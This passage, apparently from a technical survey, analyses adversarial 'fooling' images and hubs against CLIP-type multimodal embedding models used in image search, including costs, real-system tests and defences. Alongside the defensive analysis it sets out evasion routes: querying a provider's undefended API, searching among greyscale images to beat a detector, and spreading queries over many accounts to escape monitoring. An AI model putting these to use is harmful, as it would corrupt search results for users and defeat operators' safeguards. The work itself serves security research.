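Zhang and colleagues' attack on Titan appears to cost little more than a dollar per illusion. They put the cost at $125.51 per 100 images with queries alone and $108.11 when they started from an image made with a surrogate model.

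But these costs match the average query counts, which probably leave out the failed searches. If each failure is counted as the full 100,000 queries, a successful illusion cost about $15 with queries alone and $9 with the surrogate's help, which is still cheap but about ten times the apparent price.

The same correction can't be made for a master image, because there is no success rate on Titan. The $33 estimate for Freiberger's search assumes that Titan is as easy to fool as the public CLIP model, but one measurement suggests it may be harder. Genuine image-label pairs score an average of 0.47 on Titan, compared with 0.29 on ImageBind. Zhang's illusions averaged only 0.40 to 0.42 with their single false label, so a search engine would rank them below a typical genuine match. However, Zhang's searches stopped as soon as the label changed, and longer ones might have produced higher scores.

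An attacker can check cheaply whether a master image is possible. By the formula for the ceiling, one image can average 0.47 over a long list of captions only if the captions' average similarity to each other is at least 0.22. CloudPrice lists text at $0.80 per million tokens, so embedding a thousand captions of about 15 tokens each costs roughly one cent. If their average similarity were only 0.1, no image could average more than about 0.32 over the list, and the attacker could save the $33.

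### The test on Pinecone's example application

Pinecone sells a vector database, which stores embeddings and finds those nearest to a query. Its example application for image search uses a proprietary variant of CLIP, according to Zhang and colleagues. They assumed an attacker who can upload pictures but can't see the model or change any settings.

The attacker in this test made no queries while building the hub. Zhang's group ran PGD on the public ViT version of OpenCLIP, then used the gallery of 200 bird photographs and the image queries from their simulations. The application shows five results by default.

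| | Top result | In the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Right species, no hub | 25.4% | 52.7% |
| Right species, hub added | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| Hub | 7.5% | 31.7% |

If all 201 pictures were equally likely to appear, the hub would come first in 0.5% of searches and in the top five in 2.5%. It came first about 15 times as often as that and made the top five about 13 times as often, on a model that the hub's makers had never queried.

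Zhang and colleagues call the result comparable to their simulations, which is fair for how often the hub ranked first. In their simulated attack on OpenCLIP's ViT, which used the model's weights, the hub ranked first for 4.1% of image queries. But it ranked in the top five for 61.0%, almost twice the rate on Pinecone's application. The hub also had weaker competition on Pinecone's application, where the right species ranked first for only 25.4% of searches, compared with 59.5% in the simulation.

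The damage to users was slight, since the right species lost only about one percentage point in either column. A larger gallery would probably have kept the hub out of the first five more often, because it would contain more close matches for each bird. But hubs were far more effective against text queries in the simulations, so a text search in the same application might be much more vulnerable.

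This was an example application that the researchers filled with a standard dataset, not a customer's live service, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes do without queries.

### What an attacker could gain

Freiberger and colleagues propose three uses for master images in search engines: censoring results on chosen topics, promoting a product to people who search for other brands, and degrading the service. Noise is enough for censoring results or degrading the service, but an attacker promoting a product needs a picture that people can recognise.

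An LVE image therefore can't promote a product. To promote one without the weights, an attacker would have to start from a photograph of the product and stay close to it. Hubs made this way with queries alone rarely ranked first, whereas those made on closely related public models usually did.

An attacker who wants to censor search results needs more than one master image, because each one pushes the hidden pictures down by only one place. Freiberger and colleagues suggest inserting enough master images to fill the first page, but they didn't test this. Slightly altered copies of one image should score almost the same, so unless the search engine removes near-duplicates, ten master images would need hardly more queries than one. The attacker would need 10,000 ordinary adversarial images to fill ten places for each of 1,000 search terms, if each image filled one place for one term. Ten master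 images could be enough if each worked for all the terms.

| Harm | Closest evidence without the weights | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring a topic | A hub made on ImageBind came first on OpenCLIP for every caption in its cluster | That several images can fill a results page |
| Promoting a product | Hubs from related public models came first for about 76% of captions | That this works in a real shop and raises sales |
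| Degrading the service | An LVE image beat 97.92% of genuine photographs for 25 labels | That enough users would notice or leave |

The motive for manipulating deployed systems is the least speculative part of the threat. Zhang and colleagues cite music platforms such as Spotify, which constantly fight people who manipulate the system to get their recordings played. Sellers in online shops have a similar motive to raise their place in the results.

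CLIP scores also serve other purposes that a fooling image might exploit, such as judging the output of image generators. Chen and colleagues aimed FoCLIP at the metric CLIPScore. Their image that averages nearly 0.66 over famous titles would get a CLIPScore of about 1.6, although the scale is meant to end at roughly 1. On those titles, a generator that ignored its prompt and always returned this image would beat one that followed the prompt. Anyone who looked at the pictures would notice, but an automatic leaderboard might not detect the problem.

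Chen's group had the model's weights. A contest that kept its scoring model secret would still give contestants the access LVE needs if it told them their scores. Limiting entries to a few hundred would probably stop LVE.

CLIP is also used to filter training data. LAION-400M excluded image-caption pairs that scored below 0.3, so a fooling image with a false caption could pass by scoring above that threshold, without having to score higher than any genuine photograph. To plant one false pair, an attacker would need only an illusion. This is a conjecture, because the studies by Freiberger, Zhang and Chen didn't test fooling images against such a filter. Hidden weights matter less here if the filter uses a public version of CLIP.

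### Is querying the likeliest attack?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a few encoders dominate real deployments, so an attacker can often guess which type a system uses and include a related model among the surrogates. If they are right, querying a hidden model is often unnecessary. The surrogate attack incurs no fees, leaves no trace before the upload, and produces an image that still looks like a photograph. Images made on surrogates alone rarely fooled Titan, so querying is more relevant to models like it.

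Another objection is that search pages often rank results without showing scores. This is a serious obstacle if the attacker has no other source of information. To run LVE, the attacker would have to upload all 558,000 candidates and search for ten titles after each one, a total of 5.6 million searches. The first candidates would never appear on the first page of results, so the attacker would learn nothing from them. But if the site uses a commercial embedding model, the attacker can open an account with the provider, do the whole search there, and upload only one image to the search engine under attack.

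The provider could see the queries, but their number alone isn't suspicious. *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings foundation model now generally available in Amazon Bedrock* (AWS, 2023) gives a stock photography company with hundreds of millions of images as its example of a typical customer. The 558,000 candidates would be less than 1% of such a collection. To detect the attack, the provider would have to look at the images, since thousands of similar pictures of noise are easier to recognise as an attack than a high query count.

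An attacker may also have simpler options, such as a seller writing a rival's brand name on a product photograph. This takes no queries and exploits CLIP's sensitivity to written words, but it works for only a few words at a time, and shoppers can see them. A master image matches many more searches, but its advantage shrinks if the search engine also ranks results by titles, clicks or sales, because few people will click on a picture of noise.

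Neither Freiberger's group nor Zhang's describes anyone other than researchers using a fooling master image or an adversarial hub against a live search engine. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because natural hubs also turn up for searches they don't fit, so an operator could easily mistake a strange picture in the results for an ordinary error.

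## Defences and whether they survive a new search

A fair test of a defence uses images mined after the defence is in place, by an attacker who knows how it works. A defence can stop old images even if a new search can get around it. For example, narrowing the modality gap almost disabled Freiberger and colleagues' old fooling images, but a newly mined SGD image still outscored 63.2% of the genuine photographs. The attacker should know the defence because security shouldn't depend on keeping the system secret. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which Zhang and colleagues apply to search engines.

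### Changing the model

Freiberger's group tried to teach CLIP to recognise fooling images. They added an "off-manifold" token to ImageNet's class labels and trained ViT-L/14 for one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. To each batch of 20 photographs they added two images that the model had to match with the token, one decoded from random noise and one from an LVE search. After each training step, the search ran one more generation against the updated model, about 64,000 generations in all, so the fooling image kept adapting.

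After the training, noise and the original fooling image both scored well below the average genuine photograph. The researchers then ran a new LVE search on the trained model, and the new image scored about as high as the average photograph for every targeted label. They conclude that the training didn't suppress new images at all. That may be slightly too harsh, because the new image outscored only about half of the photographs, while the original LVE image outscored nearly all of them before the training. It's hard to say with only one image from before the training and one from after.

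The defence probably failed because the model saw only one fooling image at a time, each a slight variation on the last. It could learn to recognise that one family of images and still be fooled by images that a search from a different starting point finds. Restarting the search many times during training would test this explanation.

Adversarial fine-tuning is a similar idea for small perturbations. At each step, a program runs a short attack on the current model to find the most damaging change to each photograph, then adjusts the image encoder to reduce the damage:

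$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\;\text{loss}\big(g_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The methods differ in their training loss (Fu and Zhang's survey). TeCoA trains the encoder to match the altered photograph with its correct label. PMG-AFT also uses the original CLIP as a guide. FARE needs no labels, and keeps the altered photograph's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the unaltered photograph.

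The table shows classification accuracy. The first two columns of figures are averages over the nine datasets in Fu and Zhang's comparison. The other two come from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026), which used five other datasets and tested models fine-tuned against changes of up to 4 steps out of 255.

| Model | Unaltered, nine datasets | Attacked, bound of 1 | Unaltered, five datasets | Attacked, bound of 4 |
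|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.6% | 2.4% | 67.1% | 0.2% |
| FARE | 46.6% | 17.8% | 57.8% | 6.5% |
| TeCoA | 33.9% | 21.1% | 47.8% | 13.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 36.0% | 23.2% | 50.8% | 15.1% |

Fine-tuning lowers ordinary accuracy by between 9 and 26 points, and even the best of these models gets most attacked images wrong. FARE loses the least accuracy but also resists attacks the least.

These tests are weak evidence about fooling master images. The attacks only had to produce a wrong label, and their bounds were far below the 15 or 16 that gradient attacks on many captions have used. LVE has no bound, and training an encoder to give stable outputs for images near photographs may not affect how it treats noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that classifiers which resist perturbations accept a less varied set of images, which is some reason to hope that the defence would help. To test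 this, researchers would have to mine master images on a fine-tuned CLIP. They would also have to check how well genuine photographs still score, since a fooling image can outscore them more easily on a less accurate model.

### Screening images

A site can also reject suspicious uploads without changing the model. Freiberger and colleagues trained an image classifier, VGG19, to tell ImageNet photographs from copies altered by PGD. They made 40,000 altered copies and used most of them for training. The classifier correctly labelled 99.01% of a separate test set.

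To save compute, they ran PGD for only 100 steps per image instead of 1,000, and attacked the small ViT-B/32 instead of the larger models they had fooled elsewhere. The test images were made the same way as the training images, so the result doesn't show whether the detector would catch LVE images, images from longer runs, or images mined on other models.

Half of the test images were fooling images, which is also far from what a real site receives. If the error rate of 0.99% applied equally to fooling and ordinary images, and a site received 100 fooling images and a million ordinary ones, the detector would catch about 99 of the fooling images and wrongly reject about 9,900 ordinary ones.

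An attacker with a copy of the detector can add it to the objective and minimise

$$-\min_k s(x,c_k)+\mu\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the detector assigns to "fooling image" and $\mu$ sets how much this counts. The detector is a neural network too, so small perturbations can probably fool it. An attacker without a copy could train a similar detector from the published recipe. Freiberger's group tried neither.

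Chen and colleagues propose a test that needs no training. Converting their fooling images to greyscale cut the CLIP score by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original photographs. Their test measures the average change over the captions,

$$D(x)=\frac1n\sum_k\big|s(x,c_k)-s(\text{grey}(x),c_k)\big|,$$

and flags an image if both $D(x)$ and its ratio to the original score exceed set thresholds.

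Chen's group reports a success rate of 91%, which it calls accuracy in one place and precision in another. But the altered images were photographs optimised for their own class label, such as a photo of a dog made to score even higher for "dog". The group adjusted the thresholds to suit the score distributions and describes no separate set of images for the final test. The method also compares scores for the captions that the attacker targeted, which a search engine's operator would have to guess.

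Chen's group argue that evading the test is difficult because greyscale conversion destroys the colour changes that raise the score most. An attacker could avoid this conflict by searching only among greyscale images. Conversion leaves these unchanged, so $D(x)$ is zero whatever the image scores. The search would have a third as many pixel values to adjust and might reach a lower score, but it only has to beat genuine photographs, which score about 0.3. A site that rejected every greyscale upload would also reject black-and-white photographs.

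JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of a perturbation. On ImageBind, compression cut the success rate of illusions, the photographs altered to match one false caption, from 100% to 5%. The researchers then built an approximation of JPEG compression into the attack so that the gradient included its effect, and 88% of the new illusions still worked after compression.

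The same experiments included a check that compares an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred, tilted or recoloured versions. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for ordinary illusions, so the two were easy to separate. For illusions made to withstand JPEG compression, the average was 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of the photographs.

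Making an attack resist JPEG compression weakens it. The JPEG-resistant illusions had a cosine of about 0.4 with their false captions, compared with 0.77 for illusions made in the same number of steps without this requirement. A cosine of 0.4 is enough to fool a classifier, but an adversarial hub needs a cosine of about 0.69 with the text centre to match the average score of true pairs.

This may be why hubs lost more of their effect. Zhang and colleagues built hubs to withstand several transformations, including JPEG compression, blurring and colour changes. These hubs came first for 24.6% of queries on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for ordinary hubs on an undefended system. That is still a serious failure. Even without an attack, the transformations reduced how often the right photograph came first by an average of 14.1%.

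### Repairing the embedding

Test-time defences try to repair an image's embedding when the image arrives, without retraining the model. One of them, test-time counterattack (TTC, 2025), adds a perturbation of its own. It looks for the small change that moves the embedding $g(x)$ as far as possible from where it is:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|.$$

If an attack has moved an image's embedding to the wrong place, a counterattack that moves it away again will often help. Counterattacking an ordinary photograph may do harm, so the method first adds a little random noise to the image and uses the resulting shift in the embedding to decide whether to counterattack.

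Kim and Um found that TTC performs poorly under strong attacks. Against 100 steps of PGD with a bound of 4, it classified only 6.8% of images correctly, averaged over ten datasets. Their own method, MAC, counterattacks both the image and a slightly altered copy, then averages the scores. The counterattack is stronger when the embedding is more sensitive to such alterations. MAC classified 45.2% of images correctly under the same attack. On unaltered photographs it got 58.7% right, compared with 58.9% for plain CLIP.

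In that test, the attacker optimised the images against CLIP alone. When Kim and Um let the attacker optimise against the whole MAC procedure, accuracy fell to 17.5%. They present this as a sign of resilience, because TTC's accuracy on the same images was only 2.4%. But knowing about the defence let the attacker remove about three fifths of MAC's benefit, and a better attack might remove more.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, apply many transformations to each image and compare how its embedding shifts. The shifts are mostly in the same direction if the image has been attacked, but scatter if it is an ordinary photograph. When an image appears to have been attacked, the method moves its embedding further in that shared direction. With this defence, CLIP labelled attacked photographs correctly more often than unaltered ones.

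This odd result suggests that how well the method works depends heavily on the kind of attack. The attacker had used each photograph's true label to push the image's embedding away from that label, so reversing the push points towards the correct label. An attack that pulls the image towards chosen captions without using the true label would presumably reveal less about the correct label.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP but not the defence, because CLIP's weights are public and operators usually keep test-time defences private. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who makes an image on a public model, uploads it once and gets no feedback, but less so for one who can see the image fail and try again, especially since the code for both MAC and this method is public.

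The assumption fails if the attacker can query the defended system. If a service repairs each embedding before returning its scores, LVE optimises the image against the repaired scores, even if the attacker doesn't know there is a defence. Random transformations would make the scores noisier and the search slower. But the assumption holds for the first attempt if the attacker runs the search through a provider's undefended interface and then uploads the result to a site that has added its own defence.

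Both methods also rely on attacked images being unusually sensitive to transformations, but the JPEG-resistant illusions had lost most of that sensitivity. Neither Kim and Um nor Liu's group reports tests on images that match many captions. If one of these hubs started as a product photograph, a repair might restore the product's own embedding. A noise image has no correct caption, so a repair would only need to move it away from the targeted captions.

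### Correcting the ranking

A search engine can also lower the scores of images that match too many queries. Querybank normalisation does this with a stored collection of typical queries, called the bank. Its designers meant it for natural hubs, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on adversarial ones. It works like this:

1. The system scores every image in the gallery against every query in the bank and lists the images that appear among the top results at least once.
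2. For each image, it stores the scores $p_1,\dots,p_K$ of the bank queries that fit it best.
3. When a user's query arrives, the system ranks the gallery as usual. If the top image isn't on the list from step 1, the ranking stands.
4. If the top image is on the list, the system replaces each image's score $s$ with $e^{\beta s}/\sum_i e^{\beta p_i}$ and ranks the images again. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

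Suppose $\beta=20$ and $K=3$. A hub scores 0.40 for the user's query, and 0.41, 0.40 and 0.40 for the three bank queries it matches best. The right photograph scores 0.31 for the user's query, and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.12 for its three best bank queries. The correction changes the hub's score to 0.31 and the photograph's to 2.7. The photograph now ranks above the hub because it matches the user's query better than any bank query, while the hub matches its best bank queries just as well as the user's.

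These are the results for hubs built on ImageBind:

| Hub and queries | Hub first, no correction | Hub first, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| General hub, all queries | 85.1% | 0% |
| Hub for one word, queries containing it | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Hub for one cluster, queries in it | 100% | 95.3% |
| Hub for one cluster, all queries | 8.6% | 0.1% |

With a general hub in the gallery, the right photograph came first for 10.9% of queries before the correction and 49.7% after it. That is slightly better than the 48.4% without the general hub or the correction, probably because the correction also lowers the ranking of natural hubs. The general hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of queries after the correction.

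Hubs aimed at one topic survive because the correction can't lower a hub's score much when the hub scores highly for few of the queries in the bank. With 1,000 clusters, a bank of 1,000 similar captions would contain about one caption from each cluster, so it would hardly cover any one topic.

The correction may even make such a hub harder to notice, because it removes the appearances outside the hub's own topic that might have drawn attention to it. An average cluster contains 0.1% of all captions, so a hub that comes first for 0.1% of all queries rarely appears for queries on other topics.

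Querybank normalisation removes the main advantage of a master image, since covering all the clusters with separate hubs would take about 1,000 images instead of one. It does much less against someone who wants to hide one topic or promote one product. Zhang and colleagues built all these hubs without accounting for the normalisation and left adaptive attacks for future work, so the 0% applies only to an attacker who doesn't expect this defence.

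Zhang's group think the full method takes too much computation for a large, changing gallery, because the bank might need millions or billions of queries and the system has to recompute its lists and stored scores after every upload. If the system updates them only occasionally, each new hub stays uncorrected until the next update. A variant more than 100 times faster still ranked the general hub first for 3.3% of queries and in the top ten for 45.2%. That 3.3% is 825 queries, eight times as many as the most frequent natural hub gets.

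This may take less computation than they suggest. A new image doesn't change the stored scores of the other images, so the system only has to score the new image against the bank and check whether it enters the top results for any query. With a million queries and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, this takes about a billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. The system could finish before the image goes live, so there would be no unprotected period. A bank of a billion queries would take a thousand times as much computation.

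### Watching the queries

A company that sells embeddings could try to detect the search itself. It would store the embeddings of recent images, compare each new image with them, and investigate a customer who submits too many close matches. This would need little storage, because the 558,000 candidates in the LVE search for the painting titles would take up about 2.3 gigabytes as vectors of 1,024 numbers.

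The Square Attack should be easy to spot. With a bound of 16, every candidate stays within 16 steps of the same photograph, so no pixel value differs by more than 32 between any two candidates. A customer who submitted 100,000 such near-copies would stand out. Gradient estimation also involves submitting many slightly altered versions of one image.

LVE is harder to detect early in the search because its candidates differ more. Freiberger and colleagues started from a latent vector whose values had a variance of 1 and made each candidate by adding random steps with the same variance. Two candidates from the first generation therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in latent space. A monitor that compared their pixels might treat them as unrelated pictures of noise.

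As CMA-ES converges on an image, it has to take smaller steps. If the centre keeps a variance of about 1, the cosine between two candidates is about $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the step size. It rises to 0.92 at a step size of 0.3 and to 0.99 at 0.1, so even a monitor that compares pixels should eventually find many close matches. One that compares embeddings could detect the search much earlier, because CLIP probably gives most noise images similar embeddings. A good monitor should therefore catch an ordinary LVE run, but neither Freiberger's group nor Zhang's tested its searches against one.

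An attacker could spread the search over 100 accounts, with about 5,600 images each, and mix in ordinary photographs. The company could respond by comparing images across all its customers. But honest customers also submit near-copies, such as video frames or products photographed on the same white background. A strict threshold would block some honest customers, and a loose one would give the attacker more time.

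Monitoring can't detect surrogate attacks, because the attacker sends the company no queries. Model extraction would also be hard to detect, because a request for embeddings of a million varied photographs looks like one from an ordinary customer.
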